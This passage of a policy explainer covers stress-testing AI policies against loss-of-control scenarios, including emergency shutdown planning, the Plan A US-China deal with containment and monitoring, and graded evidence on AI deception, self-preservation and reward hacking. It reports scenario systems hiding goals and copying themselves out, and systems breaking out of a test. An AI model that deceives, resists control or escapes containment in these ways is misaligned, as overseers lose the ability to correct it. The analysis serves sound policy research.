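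- *Discuss* how other people, such as citizens or officials in another country, would read the scenarios.
- *Identify* what the UK could influence, and whether the proposal makes some scenarios more likely.

Groups discussing AI control should not skip the final prompt, even at the end of a long workshop, because a policy can change whether control holds.

The scenarios contain no policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. If a scenario already included a British law on AI incidents, a team testing that law would have no baseline without it. Leaving out government action also makes the scenarios a poor guide to how Britain would fare, since ministers would presumably respond to recession-level unemployment.

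The office does not always follow its own rule. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the Five Eyes intelligence allies, which include the UK, have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI. A team testing whether Britain should push for such standards would be using a scenario in which it apparently already has.

Groups may also be unsure what they are allowed to change. The office's timetable for the workshop, *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), tells them not to alter a scenario to make a policy work better, yet the last prompt asks whether the policy would alter the scenario. A group can do both if it changes only what the policy would cause and can explain how. For example, it may assume that British inspectors would find a fault in a British hospital's software, but not that their success would persuade China to end an arms race.

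The office recommends two other exercises. In one, *backcasting*, people choose a future they want and work backwards, asking what had to happen before each step. They then mark each step as wholly, partly or not at all within their control. For a limit on AI training, the final step might be the first inspection of a data centre. Before that, countries would need a register of chips, and before that, an agreement between the United States and China. A British team would control almost none of this, so its action plan would mostly be ways to influence other governments.

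The other exercise tests a plan against *shocks*: a policy unexpectedly fails, a trend unexpectedly stops, or some other unexpected event happens. In the office's example of a failed policy, governments and leading AI companies agree on safety checks, but the checks don't work because nobody can test a general-purpose system in every use. A team with time for only one controlled scenario could add this shock halfway through to see what happens to its plan if the AI only seemed to be under control.

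### Three policies in two scenarios

The table applies the method to three policies that a British government might consider. It uses the two most similar scenarios in the British set: Transformation Economy, in which AI generally obeys people, and Take-Off, in which the leading system has hidden goals.

| Policy | Transformation Economy (control holds) | Take-Off (control fails) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
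| Use AI agents in public services as quickly as possible | Helps: the agents act as intended and services improve, but Britain depends on two American companies | Harms: departments give more access to systems that may have hidden goals, and staff approve advice they don't understand | Harmful if control fails |
| Build an emergency capacity for loss-of-control incidents | Helps a little: AI systems generally obey, but the same staff and backups are useful after a cyberattack | Helps if officials can act on early warnings; useless if they have to wait for proof | Robust, if officials can act early |
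| Agree on verified international limits on training the most capable AI | Costs more than it gains by 2030: the systems are obedient, and scientific progress slows | Could prevent the loss of control if the limits start early enough; too late once the system is running | Useful only if control fails |

If shorter waits were the only measure of success, the AI agents would pass in both scenarios. In Take-Off, claims might go through faster than ever while the department lost the ability to correct the systems handling them. The group also has to decide whether the systems available to the public in Take-Off, which are about six months behind the best ones, have hidden goals, because the scenario leaves this unclear. If they don't, using them in public services would do much less damage.

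A revised policy could keep much of the benefit. The government could let agents handle letters, appointments and routine claims, but not payment systems or hospital equipment. It could keep enough trained staff to run essential services for a month without AI, and switch the agents off for one day a year to check that the staff can cope. In Transformation Economy, the government would save less money while income tax receipts were falling and welfare spending was rising. In Take-Off, the agents would be no more trustworthy, but the department could stop using them without leaving patients untreated. The revised policy would not restore control over the leading system, so it still isn't robust, but it moves from "harmful" to "useful only if control holds".

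A second supplier would be a useful further safeguard in Transformation Economy, where two companies lead the market, but not in Take-Off, where one partnership controls access to all the most advanced systems.

The conclusion about training limits is less certain, because AI is also more capable in Take-Off. The group can check it by running the policies through the version of Take-Off without hidden goals. The agents do well there, so the loss of control makes them harmful in the original. Training limits are useful in this version too, because the arms race could still lead to war.

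Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a broader version of this argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers, threatens liberal democracy, and risks loss of control. The limits are therefore useful if AI becomes powerful enough to frighten rival countries, whether or not control fails.

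The limits might even be useful in Transformation Economy after 2030. The Government Office for Science warns in its outlook to 2040 that AI could take over AI research completely and suddenly produce much more capable systems that are harder to keep aligned. A team planning for 2040 should therefore value the limits more highly than one planning for 2030. But they may be hard to get, since both scenarios have the lowest score for international cooperation.

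### Planning for an emergency

The emergency capacity does best in the table, but that result depends on what the capacity includes. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that accidents and deliberate resistance need different responses. In an accident, many AI systems might compete for electricity or money too quickly for people to intervene. Breaking the connection between the systems stops the trouble, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading. An AI system that resists control will adapt to whatever people do, so a government needs a planned series of increasingly strong measures, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, the power supply.

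Responders would have to remove the threat before they restored power or networks, because hidden copies of the system could otherwise start up again. But a long power cut could kill many people by stopping medical equipment and food deliveries. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to strengthen food and medicine supplies and backup power in advance. Leaders who know their country can survive a shutdown are more likely to order one when they need to.

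These preparations are also useful if control holds. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life as agents spread, and that countries should make resilience a core part of their AI strategies. A hospital's backup generator helps whether a rogue AI, a criminal or a storm cuts the power.

Knowing when to act is harder. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) finds no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. In Take-Off, the system hides its goals so well that officials who had to wait for proof would never act. However, a leaked memo suggests that the system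 tried to copy itself to an outside server. A better plan would name such evidence as a trigger and keep the early responses mild enough that a false alarm would do little harm. For example, officials might disconnect the system from government networks for a week, but not cut off a city's electricity.

Even then, Britain could protect only its own networks, because an American partnership controls the leading systems. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, recommends diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War hotlines. These would be useful in both scenarios, though in Take-Off officials would have to consider whether the AI could listen in or impersonate the person at the other end.

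Governments have started to prepare for AI emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society points out that the United States has no federal plan for responding when a system becomes dangerously capable.

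The British science ministry's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to a government statement on the parliament-tracking website Parallel Parliament. But Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. The UK Government (2026) has since asked for views on a review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which provides the national framework for crisis response. A stress test could help the review identify which powers officials would need before they had proof.

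### How the health department used the scenarios

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios to test its own strategies. It assumed that highly capable AI would exist, reasoning that the question for health and care was how Britain would use and govern it. It therefore kept the three scenarios with more capable AI and extended each further into the future to put the health system under more strain.

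The department examined every scenario from the same angles, including patients' experience, the workforce, equity and Britain's dependence on foreign technology. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, people from the AI industry and others, who judged whether the scenarios were credible and complete and described the opportunities and threats each might bring. Staff anonymised the answers, sorted them by theme and used them to refine the scenarios. This is more thorough than a two-hour workshop. Outsiders can also correct a department's mistaken ideas about how hospitals work, though they are less able to say whether an AI system would have hidden goals.

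The department also rewrote the critical uncertainties to suit its work. The original question about security covered control and malicious use. The department changed it to whether "governance frameworks can manage risk without constraining competitiveness". This is a reasonable question for a ministry that buys AI but doesn't build it, but it assumes that good rules can provide control and leaves open only whether they would constrain competitiveness too much.

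The exercise still covered control, because Take-Off remained in the set, but the new question is a poor guide to that scenario. Strict and relaxed rules might both fail against a system that passes every check and hides its goals, and a discussion about competitiveness would not help a hospital prepare. The department could have kept its own question and added another, such as "Could we treat patients safely for a month if we had to stop using AI?"

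Assuming high capability also had a drawback, because it excluded Open Frontier, a scenario in which moderately capable rogue systems cause service outages and hostile states often disrupt critical infrastructure. Open Frontier may be the most useful scenario in the British set for an emergency planner, because a hospital can do much more about such an outage than about a superhuman system with hidden goals.

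### Measures that opponents both support

Planners can also look for robust policies by asking people who disagree about control which measures they would both support. Each person already has a scenario in mind, so if someone who expects control to hold and someone who expects it to fail both want the same measure, it has in effect passed a test in both scenarios, each judged by someone who believes in it.

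Two groups with very different expectations tried this in 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, think AI will probably transform the world within a decade or so. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect it to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. After a workshop where participants looked for short-term disagreements and found surprisingly few, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the five together to write a joint statement. The magazine Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

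All five agree that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They think current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons and government decision-making. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check the systems, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They want governments to hire enough technical experts to follow what the companies are doing. They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn how to use it.

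Their list fits the revised policy on public services well, since it supports using AI agents for ordinary work and keeping them away from critical systems. This gives the revision some independent support, because the five reached their position by arguing about AI in general, without British hospitals in mind and without filling in a table.

The agreement is weaker on control itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think that methods other than alignment, such as limits on what a system can do, will help to manage AI's effects. The *AI 2027* writers agree for weaker systems but expect those methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Their earlier *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, rejected the idea that control is enough without alignment. The two groups therefore agree most about AI that is less capable than the best humans. A planner can rely on that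 agreement in Slow Burn, but in Take-Off the groups would expect different results from the same safeguards.

Five people who all take AI safety seriously are also a narrow sample. Nobody in the group thought compulsory audits would do more harm than good, though some AI companies and politicians might. Broad words can also hide disagreements. "Transparency" could mean a yearly summary or giving inspectors access to the models, and the two would work very differently against a company trying to hide a problem. A planner should write out a jointly supported measure in enough detail for somebody to object to it before counting it as robust.

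This approach also leaves out measures that only one side wants. The joint statement does not propose international limits on AI training, which could matter enormously in Take-Off but would seem a needless sacrifice to someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology. A government that adopted only measures both sides support would never test such limits against the scenarios.

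## Testing a plan by writing out the future it needs

A stress test shows only roughly where a large proposal, such as international limits on AI training, would help. Another test is to ask a supporter to write, step by step, a plausible future in which the proposal makes things better. The AI Futures Project calls this *scenario scrutiny* and described it in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025). The group thinks many proposals for handling AGI would fail this test, because writing the scenario would expose problems that a short summary hides.

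Scenario scrutiny means looking for one future in which the policy works, whereas a stress test covers several futures. The writer therefore has to write down the control assumption the policy needs, such as "engineers learn to align superintelligence within ten years", and readers can ask how likely it is.

### What the exercise can expose

Some proposals turn out to have little content. A person who calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI may be unable to describe its first year. Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. Governments have retrained workers after earlier waves of automation, but if AI can do all office work, anyone who proposes retraining has to explain which jobs the workers would train for and how long it would take AI to automate those too.

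A plan can also leave out what happens after it reaches its goal. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the essayist Gwern asks what the United States would then do with a year's lead. It could sabotage China's projects, sell China the technology, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China caught up.

To find optimistic assumptions, the AI Futures Project suggests asking whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. For example, if two countries that have been racing to build AI sign a treaty to slow down, the writer has to explain why neither cheats. Some leaders do act on ego or whim, as one reader objected, and a writer who expects that of a president can put it in the story. The AI Futures Project asks only that the writer give a reason when someone acts against their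 own interests.

The best example is a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading AI company, OpenBrain, is using a system it can't trust to speed up its research fiftyfold, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of the system if it continues, but it will lose its lead if it stops. The law might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it does little to resolve this dilemma.

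The AI Futures Project concedes that the law requiring companies to report incidents within a week could work well if the main danger is malicious use, because courts would still be there to enforce it, and that supporters may intend it as one part of a larger package. For a small measure like this, it suggests finding a future in which the measure matters, then asking how much the writer had to distort the story to get there. The writer would need to distort the story little if failures were slow and repairable, but a great deal if the world were like OpenBrain's.

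A plan should pass this test, but passing doesn't show that the plan is good. The AI Futures Project compares the scenario to the blueprint in a builder's bid. A client can reasonably refuse to consider a bid without a blueprint, but shouldn't award the contract just because there is one. A future can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely. If a plan needs six independent things to go right and each has an 80% chance, it has only about a one-in-four chance of working (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). The AI Futures Project therefore wants policies that would also work in many other futures, and checking that requires a stress test.

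Kokotajlo would like governments to go further and hold war games in which someone is assigned to break the plan. He told Lawfare, a legal publication, about the Japanese officers who rehearsed their attack on Midway in the Second World War. In one rehearsal, the player commanding the American fleet waited to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The officers dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans would not know they were coming, but the Americans did know and did much the same thing.

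### The deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project applied the method to its own recommendations in *AI 2040: Plan A*, led by Thomas Larsen. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *Plan A*, explains that in the story the American government makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and tries to thwart the United States when it benefits from doing so. The project therefore openly exempts the American government from the equilibrium test.

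By 2028, AI dominates the presidential election, and the candidates argue over five plans:

| Plan | What the US government does |
|---|---|
| D | Lets companies race as fast as they can |
| C | Slows them by a few months, but keeps a lead over China |
| B | Slows them and also holds China back, with chip controls, cyber-sabotage or even missile strikes |
| A | Agrees with China on slower development that each can verify |
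| S | Agrees with other countries to shut down frontier development |

Under Plan A, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. They then find the existing chips. The writers estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of these, because data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers keep sales records. All the chips go into data centres that both countries can audit. The data centres used to answer customers' questions have slow connections between chips, which makes them very inefficient for training. Those used to train new AI have to publish what they do.

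If the deal between the United States and China collapsed, both countries would start racing again with far more computing power than before. The new data centres therefore have kill switches that either government can use. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China could build its own in Canada, where the United States could do the same.

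From the early 2030s, the two countries raise the permitted level of AI together, and in the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. Alexander gives several reasons for not going more slowly. Treaties break down, as the New START nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia did. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might produce a decisive advantage after a little more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so people might eventually train dangerous AI on hardware too ordinary to track.

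The plan does not assume that expert-level AI will be aligned. The AI runs in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a system out would take decades, and AI from other companies and countries monitors it. People use it to do tens of billions of researcher-years of work on alignment. By about 2040 they trust the result enough to give AI the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments still run day-to-day policy.

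The plan therefore depends on people being able to contain expert-level AI and on alignment being solvable in the time available. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that alignment has to be hard enough to make the plan necessary but easy enough to solve before the deal breaks down. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* also assumed this intermediate level of difficulty.

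### What drafting changed, and what it left thin

The writers originally wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI system that could program better than any human. While drafting, they realised that much of the technology for checking such an agreement did not exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification". This also changed what they thought governments should do now. Alexander says the technology would take one or two years to prepare, so a president who waited for a crisis before paying for it might have nothing to offer China.

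After publication, Kokotajlo noticed another problem with the order of events. In the scenario, Congress passes only minor laws before the deal with China. He told Lawfare that he now regrets this, because strict domestic rules would probably be easier to get and would make a deal more likely.

A supplement to the scenario describes how the plan could fail. In several of its disasters, the monitoring works but people respond badly: regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials approve a weak safety case because they want the project to succeed, or a leader decides to race ahead and dares the world to stop him. These cases are useful because the main story assumes good American judgement.

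In replies to readers of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one of the writers explained that the short scenarios for alternatives such as Plans B and S contain less detail and end ambiguously. According to another reply, Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Readers can see roughly why the writers prefer Plan A, but they cannot compare the plans fairly, because only Plan A was worked through to 2040.

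### Objections and replies

Limits on computing power would fail if somebody found a way to train superintelligence on modest hardware. Plan A makes companies publish their discoveries, which could include such a method. One reader of the launch post wanted restrictions on sharing such knowledge, like those for nuclear weapons. A rival draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit dangerous research as well as limit training. Defenders of Plan A reply that sudden improvements needing little computing power have been rare, as a commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argued. Secrecy could also let either government run an efficient algorithm without the other knowing.

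Plan A tries to slow research on algorithms, partly by making discoveries public so that companies gain less from them. But Romeo Dean, one of its writers, has conceded that most of the slowing would have to come from regulators. One reader tested this reliance on regulators by writing a scenario in reply. In it, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that seems to make its AI smarter, and a lenient regulator approves it. The American agency has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased AI and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time the agency raises the matter with India, European and American companies have probably copied the method. Later tests suggest that the AI may be more inclined to scheme, and the president would have to threaten war over a technical score.

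The reader concluded that regulators could at most halve the speed of progress, and that governments would do better to dismantle the chip factories. The figure is a guess, but the story is more persuasive than a general complaint about bureaucracy because it identifies the steps at which Plan A might fail. One of the plan's writers agreed that dismantling the factories might be as good or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if the rest of the world had given up its chips.

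Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, also dislikes the plan's growing stock of chips, which he calls "dry tinder". Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make research about three times faster. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates that a tenfold cut would make the jump to superintelligence six times slower. If the sixfold estimate is closer, limiting chips would slow AI progress more, and a collapse of the deal after years of building chips could be more dangerous.

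Even good monitoring helps only if someone acts on what it finds. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects people working with AI on alignment to reach wrong answers and press on when they should stop. He still thinks trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. Plan A would be stronger if the deal specified in advance which results would trigger that switch.

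The deal in *AI 2040* has no such rule for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. American experts think this is dangerous and Chinese regulators disagree, so the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until both agree to a ban. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic objects that governments would want to know how such disputes would be settled before they gave a rival the power to wreck their economies. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but the warning of an AI breakout might come from a panel of experts who disagree with each other. Kokotajlo replied that transparency and improvised bargaining would still be better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose a better procedure. He may be right about what happens once a deal exists, but his reply gives governments little reason to sign one.

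The governments might never get that far. According to the plan, China could plausibly accept, partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. But the same critic puts the American lead at only about eight months and points out that China leads in robots, batteries and electricity. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that the Communist Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its security. Kokotajlo answers that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become keener if China caught up, but this doesn't help if both governments expect to win. Kokotajlo gives Plan A only an 18% chance of happening, up from 15% before OpenAI's systems broke out of a test and hacked another company in July 2026.

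Other critics think the danger is exaggerated. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that alignment has improved along with capability, because customers want AI that does what they ask. Larsen replied that Plan A first scales AI quickly to the level of top human experts, rather than pausing it now. Even Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence soon, says the plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence did not arrive before 2050.

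The scenario can't settle this disagreement, because it assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. A planner could also test the plan in the British Slow Burn scenario, where AI progress slows after 2028. In that case, the United States and China would have made their data centres vulnerable to each other to prevent superintelligence when it was not imminent.

### What the detail was worth

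*Total research transparency would be nice*, from Planned Obsolescence, observes that a treaty to slow AI is an old and simple idea, and a paragraph is enough to argue that it would need inspections. By writing out the years before the treaty, the AI Futures Project discovered that governments would have to fund the inspection technology first. The story also had to get two presidents through an argument, which led critics to notice that Plan A had no rule for settling disputes. After one critic complained about surveillance, Kokotajlo said the plan would still work if people could keep more of their AI use private and download advanced models. Governments can use these findings even if they reject Plan A as a whole.

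The detail is much weaker evidence that Plan A is the best choice. The AI Futures Project has asked for equally concrete scenarios of an indefinite halt, strict domestic regulation, limits on countries' chip stocks and a single international AI project. People who favour those plans should write the scenarios, since they have the most reason to look for ways around the plans' difficulties. Until they do, Plan A will look both more complete and more flawed than the alternatives, because nobody has examined the alternatives as closely.

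## Weighing policies when the odds of losing control are disputed

A stress test can show that a policy helps if people keep control of AI and does harm if they lose it, but the government still has to decide whether to adopt the policy. If officials agreed on the probability of losing control, they could use it to weigh the benefit against the harm. Since they don't agree, they have to use either a disputed estimate or a decision rule that doesn't require one.

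### Whether to give odds at all

The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its five scenarios as out of scope. One good reason not to give odds is that the scenarios overlap. The office expects the real future to contain elements of each, so anyone who wanted odds that added up to 100% would first have to make the scenarios mutually exclusive. The office is more willing to forecast single trends. For example, it expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced work, but its key findings include no such forecast about control.

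CIGI argues that governments should plan without waiting for agreement on the odds. It says that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make having no plan irresponsible, because the consequences would be so large. The 5% is hypothetical and refers only to the technology arriving. If people then had a 50% chance of losing control, the chance of losing it within five years would be 2.5%. That is high enough to justify emergency plans, which are fairly cheap, but it is a much weaker argument for giving up most of AI's benefits.

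Another approach is to grade the evidence instead of estimating the odds. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to, covered the whole property, and would apply outside the experiment. The resulting labels range from "highly plausible" to "highly implausible", with "speculative" for evidence that is very weak or contradictory.

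Six properties came out as "weakly plausible":

- strategic deception
- self-preservation
- persuasion
- agency, the ability to plan and act independently
- reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way a system is scored
- goal misgeneralisation, which means pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

Evidence on whether AI systems can copy themselves and survive elsewhere was contradictory, so that property was classed as "speculative". Situational awareness, a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, was classed as "weakly implausible".

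The label "weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the property is. An experiment may find clear deception and still get this grade because the setting was artificial. Uuk and colleagues calculated that stricter grading would lower most of the properties to "speculative", while more generous grading would raise agency and strategic deception to "highly plausible". The studies cover AI systems available up to mid-2025, so they don't include the OpenAI systems that broke out of a test in July 2026.

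Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators should neither dismiss loss of control nor take resources away from risks with better evidence. They recommend continuing to monitor, making tests more realistic, and treating loss of control separately from misuse. They also warn that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically without creating the danger, so a regulator who waits for strong evidence could wait too long. This advice is sensible for a regulator dividing a budget but less useful to a government considering a halt, which has to judge how much benefit to give up.

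### What the expert panels were asked

People in the AI industry often use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains, some of them mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Formal surveys also ask different questions:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
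|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Specialists in AI risk, late 2025 | AI acting against human goals causes a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Mean of about 17%, or 9% with cost-effective precautions |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years, at some point before 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, 10% if it is rapid |
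| The same expert panel | A single AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Median 62% |

The 2023 question comes closest to loss of control. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers asked the audience of an event at Harvard a slightly altered version of it. The average answer before the event was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023, so the result mainly shows how much the answers depend on who is asked and when.

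The 2025 figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts in three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. The study's threshold for catastrophe is low enough that a very expensive cyberattack would count, even if engineers regained control the next day.

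The 2026 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Its median expert put the chance of the much larger catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. Both are far below the 17% in the earlier study, but the results are compatible because this catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people. The studies also use different averages, and a few very high answers can raise a mean without moving the median, as they did in the 2023 survey.

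None of these questions is specifically about loss of control. Obedient AI could kill a tenth of humanity in a war, and people could lose control permanently without anyone dying. The forecast for smaller disasters is still useful to emergency planners. Superforecasters put the chance of such a disaster at 70%, slightly higher than the experts did, and forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Officials can therefore justify backup systems without settling the dispute about extinction.

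Better wording would not remove the dispute over the odds of losing control. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned experts put it at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

### Three rules for one decision

An invented example shows when disagreement about the odds matters. A government can accelerate AI development, halt it, or take a middle course, letting companies proceed only if they have a tested way to stop their systems. The scores below measure how much better or worse off people would be than today. For now, suppose the chance of losing control is the same under every policy.

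| Policy | Control holds | Control fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 100 | −400 |
| Proceed with a tested means of stopping | 80 | −60 |
| Halt | 20 | 10 |

A halt still scores 20 if control holds, because people keep benefiting from existing AI. It scores 10 if control fails, because only weaker systems can escape.

The *expected value* of a policy is the average of its scores, weighted by their probabilities. If control has a 10% chance of failing, accelerating has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−400) = 50, compared with 66 for the middle policy and 19 for halting. Accelerating has the highest expected value if the chance of failure is below 5.6%, the middle policy does between 5.6% and 46%, and halting does above 46%.

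Officials therefore don't have to agree on an exact number. One who says 10% and another who says 40% would choose the same policy. But the answers to the 2023 question fall on both sides of the lower threshold. With the median of 5%, accelerating wins by 75 to 73, while with the mean of 16.2%, the middle policy wins easily. The Harvard audience's average would favour halting. Those people were not asked about this decision, but a government that took its number from a survey could get any of the three policies by choosing which survey and which type of average to use.

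The scores matter as much as the odds. If the government thought that losing control after accelerating would be ten times worse, at −4,000, accelerating would be best only when the chance of failure was below 0.5%. Two officials might agree on a 2% chance of failure and still disagree about the policy because one gives more weight to future generations.

Other rules need no odds. *Minimax regret* picks the policy whose largest regret, or shortfall against the best policy in the same scenario, is smallest:

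| Policy | Regret if control holds | Regret if control fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0 | 410 | 410 |
| Proceed with a tested means of stopping | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Halt | 80 | 0 | 80 |

This rule picks the middle policy. The worst-case rule, also called *maximin*, compares only the policies' lowest scores, which are −400, −60 and 10, so it picks halting.

The worst-case rule is attractive when a disaster would be permanent, because nobody could learn from the mistake. But a planner following it would choose a halt even if the chance of failure were one in a billion. The rule's result also depends on which disasters the planner includes. If a rival could ignore the halt and lose control of its own system, the worst score for halting might be far below 10.

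A stranger defect of minimax regret is that removing an option nobody was going to choose can change the decision. Suppose parliament would never allow the government to accelerate, so officials remove that option. The best score if control holds drops from 100 to 80. The largest regret for halting falls to 60, while the middle policy's stays at 70, so the rule switches from the middle policy to halting. A planner who uses this rule should check whether the answer stays the same when the list of options changes.

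### How well stopping works

If the middle policy scored −100 instead of −60 when control fails, its largest regret would rise to 110, and halting would become the best choice under minimax regret. The switch happens at −70, so a 10-point change in one uncertain score is enough to change the recommendation. Expected value is less sensitive here, but with the score at −100, halting is best when the chance of failure is above 35%, down from 46%.

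The −60 is easier to judge if the planner writes down how it was calculated. Suppose a successful emergency stop scores 25 and an unsuccessful one scores −400, the same as acceleration. If stopping works 80% of the time, the average is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × (−400) = −60. If it works about 71% of the time, the average is −100. Under the regret rule, that difference of nine percentage points is enough to change the choice between proceeding and halting.

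The average also hides the worst outcome. If the planner gives unsuccessful stops their own column, the middle policy can end at −400 too. Its largest regret becomes 410, and the planner would choose halting under both minimax regret and the worst-case rule. Expected value gives the same answer whether or not the planner splits the column, but a group that uses the other two rules to avoid arguing about odds can get a result that depends on how someone drew the table.

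### When the policy changes the odds

A means of stopping AI might also make failure less likely, for example if tests reveal faults early. Suppose control has a 30% chance of failing and the middle policy cuts this to 20%. With the original scores, the policy's expected value rises from 38 to 52. It was already the best of the three at 30%, but the extra 14 points could justify spending more on testing.

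The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted expected a larger proportional effect, lowering their estimate for misaligned AI from about 17% to 9% if precautions were taken. However, the study described the precautions only as pragmatic and cost-effective, so each expert may have imagined different ones. The result suggests these experts think precautions would help, but a government can't use it to choose between audits and emergency shutdowns.

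A safeguard could also backfire. If companies put too much trust in the means of stopping and took more risks, the chance of failure might rise from 30% to 40%, and the middle policy would be worth only 24.

The same arithmetic shows why better evidence is valuable. At a 30% chance of failure, the government's best choice is worth 38. If it could learn in advance whether control would hold, it would accelerate when that was safe and halt when it wasn't, for an average of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73. Perfect information would therefore be worth 35 points. Real tests would be worth less, because they can be wrong and because waiting for them delays the benefits. This still supports Uuk and colleagues' case for spending on evaluation, without assuming that loss of control is likely.

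### Robust decision making

With more than a few unknowns, people can't work through the combinations by hand. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, sets out a way to do it by computer, called *robust decision making*. Analysts start with a policy and search for the futures in which it fails, rather than agreeing on a forecast and then looking for the best policy, as they usually do.

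Analysts first list the possible policies, the unknowns and the measures of success, and build a model that connects them. They run each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the unknowns. Then they look for the conditions that the failures have in common, a step called *scenario discovery*. These conditions define the scenarios, which planners usually choose before testing. Finally, the analysts change the policy to deal with those conditions and run it again.

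The table uses a small invented example, varying the chance that control fails and the chance that stopping then works. Each figure is the expected value of the middle policy minus that of halting, so a negative number means halting is better.

| Stopping works | 10% chance of failure | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 34 | 9 | −17 | −43 | −69 |
| 60% | 39 | 17 | −5 | −26 | −48 |
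| 70% | 43 | 26 | 8 | −9 | −26 |
| 80% | 47 | 34 | 21 | 8 | −5 |
| 90% | 51 | 43 | 34 | 25 | 16 |

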